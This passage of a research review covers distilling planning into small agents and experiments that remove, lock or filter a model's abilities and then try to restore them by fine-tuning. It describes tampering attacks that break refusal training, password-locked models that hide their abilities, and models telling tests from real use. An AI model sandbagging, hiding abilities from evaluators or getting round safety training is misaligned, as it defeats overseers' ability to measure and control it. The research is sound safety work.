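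Distilled agents characteristically fail by repeating themselves. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (Cao, Sathe and colleagues, 2026) trained eight students with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters on GPT-4.1's successful trajectories. The tasks were math problems, solved with code, and questions that required several web searches. When a search failed, a student would often repeat nearly the same search until it ran out of turns.

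The researchers measured this by scoring how closely the wording of each turn matched that of the most similar earlier turn, from 0 to 1. Some students scored almost 0.9. The problem was worse in smaller students and in later turns, which is consistent with the theory of compounding errors. It appeared even on tasks from the training data.

Their remedy, called ProD, has the student attempt the training tasks, then trains it to prefer the teacher's trajectory to its own. This training is stronger when the student repeated itself more than the teacher did or got the wrong answer. Compared with ordinary distillation, ProD raised average accuracy by 4.7 points on new problems from the same datasets and 4.9 points on related datasets. Ordinary distillation had already added about 24 and 14 points, respectively, so stalling reduced the benefit of copying but didn't eliminate it. Penalizing repeated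 words while the student wrote didn't help.

These tasks were short, however. The agents had at most ten turns and used about four on average. If stalling gets worse as a run gets longer, it could be much more damaging in a task with fifty steps.

Two other remedies start from on-policy distillation, in which the student makes its own attempts and the teacher gives feedback on them. In *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2026), the teacher corrects the student's text before a tool call runs, so that a bad call can't affect later steps. After the same amount of reinforcement learning, this raised best-of-four scores by 2.5 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter student that answered questions by searching and by 2.8 points for a 2-billion-parameter student that examined images. The gain over reinforcement learning without distillation was only 1.9 points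 in each case, and the researchers trained each version once. The method also needs the teacher's token probabilities throughout training, which a fixed archive of outputs doesn't include.

*Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (Choi, Moon and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what the student can't get from its harness, the software that manages its tools and context. The training method compares the actions the teacher prefers with and without the harness's information. Its students entered fewer unproductive loops and recovered from errors more often than students trained with ordinary on-policy distillation.

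### Lessons passed on as text

Luo and colleagues point out that an agent can store what it has learned from a teacher in the model's weights, in reusable material such as memories and written skills, or in the harness.

*Agent Memory Distillation* (Kim, Kim and Hwang, 2026) turned GPT-5-mini's successful runs into a three-level memory for a student model. At the start of a task, the student receives an overall strategy for a similar task and worked code for the task's likely parts. If a tool call fails, it also receives an example of a correct call. With reasoning turned off, the memory raised Qwen3-4B's score on AppWorld from 14.9% to 49.4%, almost matching its teacher's 50.0%.

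That result overstates the benefit, because the memory was built from the same tasks used in the test. When Kim and colleagues built the memory from 70% of the tasks and tested on the rest, the student improved from 16.1% to 41.1%. Even this gain may be overstated, because AppWorld's 168 test tasks belong to 56 scenarios, so the memory may have included tasks from the same scenarios as those in the test.

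The memory had to be concrete, since replacing its worked code with descriptions in ordinary language cut the score from 49.4% to 23.2%. The student also had to be able to use the memory, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached only 21.4%. On ToolSandbox, another test of tool use, the average gain across four students was only 3.4 points.

The lessons can also come from the weaker agent's own runs. Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Wide, Not Deep*, collected GPT-5.4-mini's runs on 35 to 50 training tasks in each of four areas, with reasoning turned off. Claude Sonnet 5 looked for patterns in the failures and wrote 40 to 130 lines of instructions, called a skill, for $1.28 to $2.44 per area. The researchers then added the skill to GPT-5.4-mini's prompt and tested the model on new tasks.

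| Tasks | Reasoning off | Reasoning off, with skill | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text game | 56.7% | 78.7% | 71.3% |
| Retail customer service | 32.5% | 40.8% | 35.0% |
| Spreadsheets | 44.7% | 56.0% | 61.3% |
| Telecom customer service | 19.2% | 33.3% | 45.0% |

One household task was to put a cool tomato in the microwave. Without the skill, the model put the tomato in uncooled, then looked around twenty times until it ran out of steps. The skill included rules to treat words like "cool" as actions to carry out and to stop repeating steps that did nothing. With those rules, the model finished the task.

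Singh and colleagues think written skills work best when the same procedure suits every case. On telecom problems, which depend on long chains of details particular to each customer, the skill recovered only 55% of the benefit of reasoning. Skills can also lower performance, as when a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, fell from 60.0% to 55.8% on retail service. Written skills seem to transfer finished plans and rules better than the ability to make a new plan. Following a finished plan is closer to using the stored turns in Hubinger and colleagues' maze than to search, though it may be enough for a familiar task.

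Restricting only a model's weights doesn't prevent people from supplying memories and instructions through the prompt. Tamper resistance measures how much further training a restriction can withstand, so it doesn't cover this method, which involves no training. The method also leaves any cap on the model's depth unchanged. A company that hosts a model could screen its customers' prompts, but it couldn't screen prompts given to a downloaded copy. To find out what a restricted model can do in practice, a developer would have to test it both with and without good memories and instructions.

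### What has transferred, and to which models

Even very small models have learned through distillation to choose a reasonable next action with familiar tools. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, ordinary distillation raised a 0.6-billion-parameter student's score on short math and search tasks from 10.6% to 49.0%. For longer tasks, the good evidence comes only from models with at least 4 billion parameters.

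Reliability has transferred less well. Kopiczko and colleagues' best 32-billion-parameter student completed 59.1% of AppWorld tasks, but completed every task in only 33.9% of scenarios. The corresponding figures for Luna were 89.3% and 82.1%. Students with up to 8 billion parameters have learned to repeat themselves less, though mainly in runs of ten turns or fewer.

Liu and colleagues tested only models as released, so it remains unknown whether a distilled student can find a new route when its usual one fails. It is also unclear how widely the copied skills apply. Kopiczko and colleagues trained separate students for AppWorld and SWE-bench, and didn't test whether a student trained on one could handle the other.

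## Inspection of traces and internals: was planning taught or already there?

If the thousand or so examples used to fine-tune s1 and LIMO only brought out an ability from pretraining, they are a poor guide to how much training a model would need if it had never learned to plan. A developer who trains a model normally and then suppresses planning has to worry mainly about fine-tuning bringing it back out, while one who keeps planning from forming needs to know whether fine-tuning can teach it from nothing.

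### Giving a model many attempts

One way to look for a hidden ability is to let the model try the same problem many times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently has probability p of success, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 50 times in a row with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so its pass@50 is about 92%. The same model would look almost incapable on a single attempt. If the chance per attempt is one in a thousand, pass@50 is only about 5%.

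*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on single attempts, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of math problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead after 128 attempts. The researchers also read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved. For 24 of them, at least one attempt contained a valid argument, so the correct answers don't seem to be luck.

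A model can become more accurate on average and yet solve fewer problems. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. One model has a 50% chance on each of three problems. Another has a 90% chance on two of them and 0.3% on the third. The second model has higher average accuracy (60% against 50%), but its average pass@256 is about 85%, while the first is almost certain to solve all three. Reinforcement learning seems to push models toward the second pattern, because a problem on which every attempt fails contributes nothing to the update.

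Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but it may do more than that. If it only made good answers more common, training a base model on its own correct answers should work about as well. When Kim and colleagues tried this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its score on new problems rose by 0.8 points. When they trained the same model on answers from its reinforcement-learned version, its score rose by 11.6 points. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also cites work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning widened the range of problems a model could solve.

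The case that training only elicits existing abilities is weaker for distillation. Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student stayed ahead of its base model however many attempts each had. Kim and colleagues found the same for the 1.5-billion-parameter student. With 256 attempts, it solved 70.0% of the 2025 AIME problems, compared with 56.7% for its base model, and another 256 attempts didn't raise the base model's score. That gap is only four problems out of 30, but the pattern also held on MATH-500.

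Kim and colleagues trained their own student model on QwQ's solutions, using only problems that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but given many attempts per problem, the student solved no more problems than the base model. They conclude that distillation expands the range of problems a model can solve only when the teacher's text contains new knowledge, and that new reasoning patterns aren't enough.

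This conclusion needs some caution, because their student learned from at most 30,000 solutions and DeepSeek's from 800,000 examples. The base model was also already able to reason in steps. Trying a step and backtracking might itself be new knowledge to a model that had never planned.

### Steering and very small weight changes

Researchers have also tried to get reasoning out of a base model without retraining it. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied nine pairs of models, each a base model and a reasoning model made from it. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's traces into a few types, based on the internal activity behind them. For each type they found a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes the base model toward that type of step when added to its internal activity.

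They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text. Wherever the two models disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's activity determines which vector to add. These are some of the scores on MATH-500:

| Reasoning model's training | Parameters | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 billion | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
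| Reinforcement learning | 32 billion | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Distillation from R1 | 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| Distillation from R1 | 32 billion | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across three math tests, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained only by reinforcement learning, while steering roughly 5% to 12% of tokens. With random vectors in place of the learned ones, the hybrids did worse than the base model alone. For models trained on written demonstrations, they recovered only about 11% of the gap.

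The paper's title therefore fits only the first group. Venhoff and colleagues think reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while distillation changes the steps themselves. They acknowledge that the low figure could also mean their method failed to find the right vectors. Even the high figure depends on a reasoning model running alongside the base model to choose each step. Knowing when to give up on a line and go back is a large part of planning, and the base model didn't supply it.

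In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) got a result that looks more like elicitation. They trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on 1,000 of R1's traces but allowed only a tiny change to each weight matrix. Each change computes a single number from the matrix's input and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the output. The model solved 7 of 30 AIME problems before training and 15 after, compared with 18 after full fine-tuning on the same traces. Across three tests, the tiny changes achieved 73% to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning.

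The small size of the adjustment suggests that training switched on an existing ability rather than building a new one, but the restriction to one direction per matrix is better evidence for this than the number of added weights. Those weights make up just under 0.03% of the model's total, but there are still almost ten million of them, and Lehnert and colleagues taught an entire network of 15 million weights to write out A* searches. Ward and colleagues also tried to control the model's reasoning through individual directions, with inconclusive results.

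The two findings may be compatible. Training on a thousand traces might mostly bring out abilities a model already has, while training on DeepSeek's 800,000 might also add new ones. Ward and colleagues expect larger datasets to produce mechanisms their model lacks.

### Tests for planning inside a network

Math scores can't show whether a model looks ahead. Jenner and colleagues could read a future move from the internal activity of the chess network Leela, but Leela might have carried that information without using it, so they tested whether it affected Leela's choice of move.

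The researchers made a small change to a chess puzzle, such as adding a pawn, that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected a weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle while replacing its activity for one square, in one layer, with the activity from the altered puzzle. The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activity in a middle layer had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. No other square mattered nearly as much, except the altered square and the square of the player's first move.

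They also found a component that carries information from this future square back to the square of the immediate move. Cutting that one connection did more damage than cutting the component's other 4,095 connections together. They chose the 22,500 test puzzles from 900,000 because Leela solved them and the weaker network did not, so the tests don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions.

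A network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examined 8,648 puzzles that Leela solves in an intermediate layer but gets wrong in its final output. The same causal tests showed that look-ahead was working on these puzzles. The last layers favored safer moves, and when the researchers steered the network away from them, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Someone who saw only Leela's original answers to these puzzles would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't look ahead.

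Language models are harder to examine, because a plan has no obvious location like a square on a board. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses sentences in which an early word depends on a later one. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". The researchers split the activity of Qwen-3 models into features that people can interpret, and found features for "accountant" that were active before the article. They tested these features in three ways:

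- Setting them to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right.
- Multiplying their strength by five made "an" much more likely where the model had been wrong.
- Strengthening them while freezing all other features had much less effect. "Accountant" therefore doesn't simply raise the probability of "an" directly. It works partly through other features that select the article.

Models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters already had some of the same features, though they were too small to succeed consistently. A model that fails a planning test may therefore need less training than one would expect from its score.

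The planning was also very limited. When the models wrote rhyming couplets, the larger ones often settled on a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. The models used different circuits, or groups of connected features, for different tasks. The researchers think models learn to plan piece by piece, starting with the cases that matter most for predicting text. If more demanding planning develops the same way, restoring it for one task might not help much with another. That would fit Belcamino and colleagues' finding that their student model failed in two new domains.

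### Search trees in written traces

Reasoning models write out far longer plans than this, but those plans may not determine what they do. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board, a game they chose because it probably appears less often in training data than chess. GPT-5 converted 9,696 traces from 14 models into search trees, which recorded every move a model had considered and every reply it expected. The average tree reached 1 to 3.5 moves ahead, depending on the model and counting both players' moves. Earlier research estimated that human players look four to six moves ahead.

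The researchers then compared two rules for predicting a model's choice from its tree. The first scored only the position immediately after each candidate move, while the second worked back from the end of every line, as a chess program does. The first rule predicted choices better for every model they fitted.

To test what caused the choice of move, the researchers deleted paragraphs from the traces of three models and had each model choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of turns. When they put back only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences, the decision changed in only 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Putting back the deeper look-ahead as well made almost no further difference.

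These models may look ahead to some extent internally, which deleting text wouldn't prevent, and the study covers only one game. Still, its results agree with the finding that students can learn from A* traces belonging to other problems. In both cases, a written search can help without working the way it appears to. Models that considered more first moves won more games, and searching deeper added no measurable benefit beyond that. A student that copies such traces could therefore play better by considering more first moves, without learning to look further ahead.

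Planning may also involve more than one ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions about PDDL problems. The simplest good account of the results was a statistical model with two abilities:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1) \times \sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

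Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a language model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ converts the difference between each ability and the matching difficulty into a probability. Because the two probabilities multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the probabilities are 90% and 20%, the model has an 18% chance of answering correctly, and raising the first to 100% would increase that only to 20%.

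Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities. Operational reasoning means working out which actions are possible now and what they would change. Structural enumeration means working out which situations are reachable at all and what every successful plan must pass through. Larger models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning but barely affected structural enumeration.

They also trained probes to predict from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was right. On questions about the result of an action, the probes were right 88% of the time. In 45% of these cases, the probe was right and the model's own verdict was wrong, so the models contained information that their verdicts didn't reflect. On two of the three kinds of question that depend most on enumeration, the probes were right only about 58% of the time. The researchers suggest that models may largely lack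 the ability to enumerate, in which case better prompts are unlikely to bring it out.

Another test supports this. On questions about which situations are reachable, giving the largest Qwen3.5 model a complete enumeration raised its accuracy from 57% to 70%. Having the model write a program to produce the enumeration lowered its accuracy to 35%, mostly because the programs misrepresented the problem or searched it incorrectly.

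This split resembles the failures of fine-tuned planners that made legal moves without getting closer to the goal. Elicitation might restore the first ability with little effort but leave the second missing. Huang and colleagues studied models without special training for planning, so their results don't show whether search traces could teach it.

### Can written search become internal?

If further training could move a written search into a student's weights, people would no longer be able to read it. Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati designed an experiment on this in *Masked Distillation*, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 0.5-billion-parameter student. The tasks are grade-school arithmetic and Countdown, the number puzzle from the Stream of Search experiments. In one version, the student trains on the teacher's full trace and solution. In the others, it learns to produce the solution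 from the problem and only 1,000, 100 or 0 tokens of the trace. The researchers also ask how each version affects performance on problems unlike those in training, where stored patterns would help less.

Leela, a chess network trained on an earlier model's search results, is the best existing example of a network that may have learned to search from such data. Its training targets showed what share of the search went to each move but not the lines of play, yet the network looks ahead. Jenner and colleagues didn't compare it with a network trained on targets made without search, so the look-ahead may come more from the demands of chess than from the search results.

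The evidence from language models is less favorable. When Kopiczko and colleagues turned off reasoning in a student trained on software tasks, nearly all of its gain disappeared. They hadn't trained the student to work without written reasoning, so this shows only that ordinary agent distillation doesn't produce that ability by accident. A model can also perform only a limited number of dependent steps in a single pass, which should prevent it from fully internalizing a long written search, though it might internalize a short one.

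### Proving that planning is absent

No inspection method can yet show that planning never formed in a model, which is the result a developer would most want. When a probe finds nothing, researchers may have tested the wrong layer or searched for the wrong pattern. Causal tests need a target, such as a chess square or the word "accountant", but a plan for a month of office work may not have one that researchers can recognize.

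Repeated failure is weak evidence too. After 256 failed attempts at a problem, Kim and colleagues could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of success was below about 1.2%. Lowering that bound to one in a million at the same confidence would take about three million failures. Rare successes matter because reinforcement learning can build on them, as Tsilivis and colleagues proved for parity in a simplified setting.

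All the language models that researchers have inspected went through ordinary pretraining. Until someone inspects a capable model whose pretraining left out planning, the most direct evidence will come from deliberately removing an ability and measuring how much fine-tuning it takes to restore it.

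## Experiments that remove or lock a capability and then fine-tune the model

Several groups have taken an ability away from a model and then measured how much training was needed to restore it. They chose abilities that are easier to isolate than planning, such as multiplying numbers or answering questions about biology.

The results depend heavily on how thoroughly the restriction removes the capability. A model that has learned to refuse a request can usually still carry it out, but fine-tuning may have no capability to restore if the developers left the subject out of pretraining.

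### Refusals

Refusals are the shallowest restriction. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how well 21 open-weight models kept refusing harmful requests after nine tampering attacks, most of which involve further training. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than 10%. They set this limit because heavy retraining can leave a model willing to answer but no longer competent.

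A grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it complied. Every model, including five versions of Llama 3 with added defenses, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

Hossain and colleagues also cite a review that compared published claims with outside tests. Papers on new defenses often report that the defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, but even the best last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. Figures for tamper resistance therefore mean little without an account of how hard the testers tried to break the defense.

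A developer who trained a model that plans, and then taught it to decline to plan, would be relying on this kind of restriction.

### Abilities hidden behind a password

A model can also perform badly at a task it is able to do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that do a task well only when the prompt contains a password. Without the password, the models imitate a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to restore the full ability without the password.

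A capability may also end up hidden without anyone intending it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

On coding and competition math, fine-tuning on a single good solution often restored most of the performance that the lock had hidden, and four solutions worked nearly as well as 512. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a written solution.

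This study came closest to locking reasoning itself in its math task. The unlocked 7-billion-parameter model worked through problems step by step, while the locked version wrote poor solutions like those of a 1-billion-parameter model. The locked model still had the ability to reason, and fine-tuning it on a few of GPT-4's solutions was enough to make it use that ability.

Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also restored performance on the others. When the researchers locked both math and coding in one model, demonstrations of either improved both, and recovery could spread even between subjects with different passwords. Demonstrations from outside the locked areas were not very effective.

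Belcamino and colleagues' fine-tuned planner showed no such spread to new domains. If a model's planning ability is only hidden, examples from one domain should restore it in several. The lack of spread suggests that the planner had no general ability to uncover, although the examples may also have been too narrow to reveal one.

Recovery depended on the quality of the demonstrations. Training on solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own level but often left them far below their full ability. Someone trying to restore planning would therefore want a teacher that plans well.

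Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning without demonstrations and recovered most of the hidden performance on two coding tasks. The method did worse on math, where the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to reward, and a model that output random tokens learned nothing.

A lock added after training might be unusually superficial, so the researchers also locked some models from the start. They trained transformers with 18 million parameters to apply a series of simple functions to four digits and write the result after each one. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that had first learned the whole task, though the total was still small.

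Applying such a series of functions resembles carrying out a plan because each result depends on the one before, but the prompt lists the functions in order, so the model doesn't have to choose the steps. Fine-tuning may also have unlocked these abilities more easily than it would unlock naturally hidden ones, because the researchers had trained each model to do the task well when it saw the password.

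### Removed facts

Unlearning is supposed to remove an ability instead of hiding it, but it is hard to check which has happened. If a model answers correctly after retraining on the facts it had unlearned, the retraining may have taught it those facts again.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts that reveal almost nothing about one another. Learning the year of one historical event, for example, helps little in guessing the year of another. They applied three unlearning methods to a whole set of facts in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. If unlearning had erased the facts, retraining on the 628 should not have helped the model with the 157.

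The retraining helped. For facts learned in pretraining, the models that had undergone unlearning reached at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining. Unlearning had left most of the information in the weights but made it harder to retrieve.

The result was different for invented birthdays, which the model had learned only through fine-tuning. After two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to chance. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on facts added by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more robust than it is. If the same is true of planning, a planning skill added by brief fine-tuning would be a poor proxy for one developed during pretraining.

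Deeb and Roger also say their test doesn't cover abilities such as coding. Coding problems share techniques, as planning problems do, so training a model on some of them teaches it how to solve others. To tell whether planning was hidden or gone, researchers would need to give the same training to a model that had never learned to plan and see whether it took longer to learn than the model whose planning had been removed or locked.

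### A removed skill: arithmetic

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison for arithmetic in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 300-million-parameter model from scratch on English text and on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems. They also trained a control model of the same design on data with no multiplication or division problems.

Researchers first trained a full model, which had learned multiplication and division, to imitate a control model that had not, until their outputs were nearly indistinguishable. They then trained both on multiplication and division for 500 steps, using about 2 million tokens of arithmetic and English. The full model recovered the skills quickly, while the control took much longer to learn them. A third network, trained from random weights to reproduce the control's outputs, learned them about as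 slowly as the control.

All three models behaved almost identically before retraining, so a developer who tested only their answers could not have predicted which would recover quickly.

A developer who wants to remove a skill usually has no such control to copy, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary unlearning. The best of their three methods cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1.3%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 87.5% to about 80%. The unlearned model still regained multiplication and division quickly.

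The researchers then distilled the unlearned model into a fresh network, which strengthened the restriction. The student relearned multiplication and division much more slowly than the unlearned model had, and in some experiments such students were almost as slow as a model that had never seen the removed material.

DeepSeek's students, by contrast, gained abilities through distillation because R1's outputs contained long worked solutions. The unlearned model's answers to multiplication problems contained almost nothing useful for a student to learn, so any knowledge of multiplication left in its weights was unlikely to reach a student trained only on its outputs.

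A developer could use this method before releasing a model by suppressing planning, distilling the result into a fresh student network and publishing only the student. That should make any leftover planning ability harder to bring out. It would not stop someone from fine-tuning the published student on the outputs of a different model that plans.

The method is expensive, because the student has to train for as many steps as the original model did. Lee and colleagues also tested a cheaper version, called UNDO, in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

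$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here θ_unlearned is the unlearned model's weights, N is a set of random weights, and β sets the strength of the noise. The fraction α controls the damage, so at α = 0 the student is an intact copy of the unlearned model, and when α and β are both 1 it is a randomly initialized network. Distillation then repairs the abilities the developer wants to keep.

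More damage made relearning slower but took longer to repair. When the researchers removed Korean from a model trained on Korean and English, an α of 0.2 helped noticeably, while removing arithmetic from another model took at least 0.55. This could mean skills are harder to remove, but the two models also differed in size and training. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute.

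Arithmetic is closer to planning than recalling facts is, because someone who knows the method can solve new problems with it. But the multiplication problems used whole numbers no larger than 20, so a table of 400 products would answer them all and, read backwards, the division problems too. The network may have stored something like that table instead of learning a procedure.

The results were also weaker on a larger model. With Gemma 2, which has 2 billion parameters, UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered the score on a general test by nearly 5%. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too briefly, using only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

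### Knowledge filtered out of pretraining

Leaving material out of pretraining avoids the difficulty of erasing it later. *Deep Ignorance* filtered out text related to hazardous biology, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and compared them with one trained on the unfiltered data.

Their stronger filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to put back harmless documents that the keywords had caught. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

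The filtered models still resisted relearning the missing subject after 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about it. Attackers usually need no more than several hundred steps, and sometimes only a few dozen, to undo safeguards that developers add after training.

These figures are impressive compared with those for other restrictions, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' pretraining data. The models were also fairly weak. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered version scored 50% on a multiple-choice biology test where guessing gives 25%, so there was limited knowledge to remove or recover.

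The filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. None of the defenses in the study withstood an attack that combined retraining with putting this information in the prompt. A model restricted from planning might do well with a worked strategy in its prompt, as the agents with written skills and memories did.

### Missing information and fast recovery

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that having no information about an ability in its weights does not guarantee that a model will be slow to recover that ability. The paper measures information by mutual information, which is zero when knowing one variable doesn't help predict the other.

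The simplest case is a model with one weight, θ, which is also its output. The weight starts at 0, and each of ten training steps moves it halfway towards the correct answer for one example. Nine examples have the answer 0. The other, which stands for the unwanted material, has the answer 1 or −1, chosen at random. Suppose it is 1.

If that example comes last, θ ends at 0.5. If it comes first, each of the nine later examples halves θ, leaving it at about 0.001. In both cases θ is positive, so we can tell that the answer was 1 and not −1. The weight therefore contains the same information about the example in both cases, although the outputs are very different.

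Now someone retrains the model on the unwanted example, and each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The loss is half the square of the gap, and the target is a loss of 0.01. The number of steps is

$$s = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(\ell_0/\varepsilon)}{-2\ln(1-\gamma)} \right\rceil$$

where ℓ₀ is the loss before retraining, ε is the target loss (0.01), γ is the retraining rate (0.1), and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The last row below applies the same formula to a model that never saw the example.

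| When the model saw the example | Weight before retraining | Loss before retraining | Information kept | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.5 | 0.125 | All | 12 |
| First | About 0.001 | About 0.499 | All | 19 |
| Never | 0 | 0.5 | None | 19 |

Recovery takes 12 or 19 steps, depending only on when the model was trained on the example. A model trained on the example first takes as long as one never trained on it, so slow recovery doesn't prove that the information is gone.

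A second construction shows that a model can recover immediately even when its output carries no information about its input. The model has two weights, a and b. It receives x, which is either 1 or −1, and outputs a × b × x. The missing capability is returning x. If a = 0 and b = 1, the output is always 0, but one training step with a learning rate of 1 changes a to 1, and the model then always returns x. If both weights are 0, the output is also always 0, but gradient descent cannot change either weight, so the model never recovers.

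A guarantee based only on missing information can therefore cover resistance to at most one training step. A stronger guarantee would also need a limit on how quickly training can change the model's behavior.

In the *Deep Ignorance* models, Rosati and colleagues found that changing the weights without changing the function they compute could erase or reverse the filtered model's advantage, though they tested only three random seeds and one training length, 293 updates. They say their proof limits what developers can certify, but that filtering and unlearning can still be useful.

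Another of their experiments suggests that how quickly a model learns a missing ability can depend more on its other abilities than on whether it once had that one. They taught BERT-Tiny, a very small pretrained language model, to recognize two categories of news and then removed that ability. The model took about 252 updates to recover it. The original pretrained model, which had not been taught the categories, learned them in about 75 updates, while a network with random weights had not learned them after 1,000.

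The comparison is imperfect because the scrubbed model was much better at recognizing other kinds of news. Still, general pretraining was enough to make an untaught skill quick to learn. That would be a serious problem for a restriction that kept planning examples out of the training data but left in everything else the model needed to plan.

### Recovery costs compared

| Study | Restriction | Retraining | Result |
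|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Refusals | Best of 40 settings for each attack | All 21 models complied under at least one attack |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Password lock on code and math | Often one demonstration | Most of the hidden performance returned |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Password lock on multiple-choice questions | A few hundred examples | Most of the hidden performance returned |
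| Deeb and Roger | Unlearned facts from pretraining | 628 other facts | At least 88% of accuracy returned |
| Lee and colleagues | Unlearned multiplication and division | Up to 500 steps, 2 million tokens | Fast recovery |
| Lee and colleagues | The same, then distilled into a fresh network | Up to 500 steps, 2 million tokens | Much slower recovery |
| Rosati and colleagues | News categories scrubbed from a tiny model | About 252 updates | Accuracy returned to at least 75% |
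| *Deep Ignorance* | Biology text filtered from pretraining | 10,000 steps, 300 million tokens | Filtered models still resisted |

Restoring a capability generally takes more training when the restriction is deeper, but the rows are not on a common scale. A training step can involve a few short questions or many long documents, and the models range from tiny networks to ones with billions of parameters. Lee and colleagues retrained on about 2% as many tokens as their arithmetic model had seen in pretraining, a much larger share than the 0.05% in *Deep Ignorance*.

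Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, which releases open-weight models, rank these defenses in much the same way in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). They consider filtering one of the most durable defenses and say that unlearning tends to obscure knowledge without removing it. They also cite Bengio and colleagues, who judge in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that training methods meant to resist tampering are promising but hard to make robust.

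Concordia AI and Z.AI argue that "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". That is true in a narrow sense, but the user may still be able to teach the model that capability, and the BERT-Tiny result shows that this can be quick. They also recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it through fine-tuning. For a restriction on planning, that would mean testing the model both as released and after serious attempts to restore planning.

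### From facts and refusals to planning

None of the studies in the table removed a model's ability to search or plan and then tried to restore it. The studies of locked math solutions and missing multiplication come closest. Any estimate for planning must therefore rely on analogy, and an estimate based on the refusal studies is likely to be wrong in a different direction from one based on the studies of facts.

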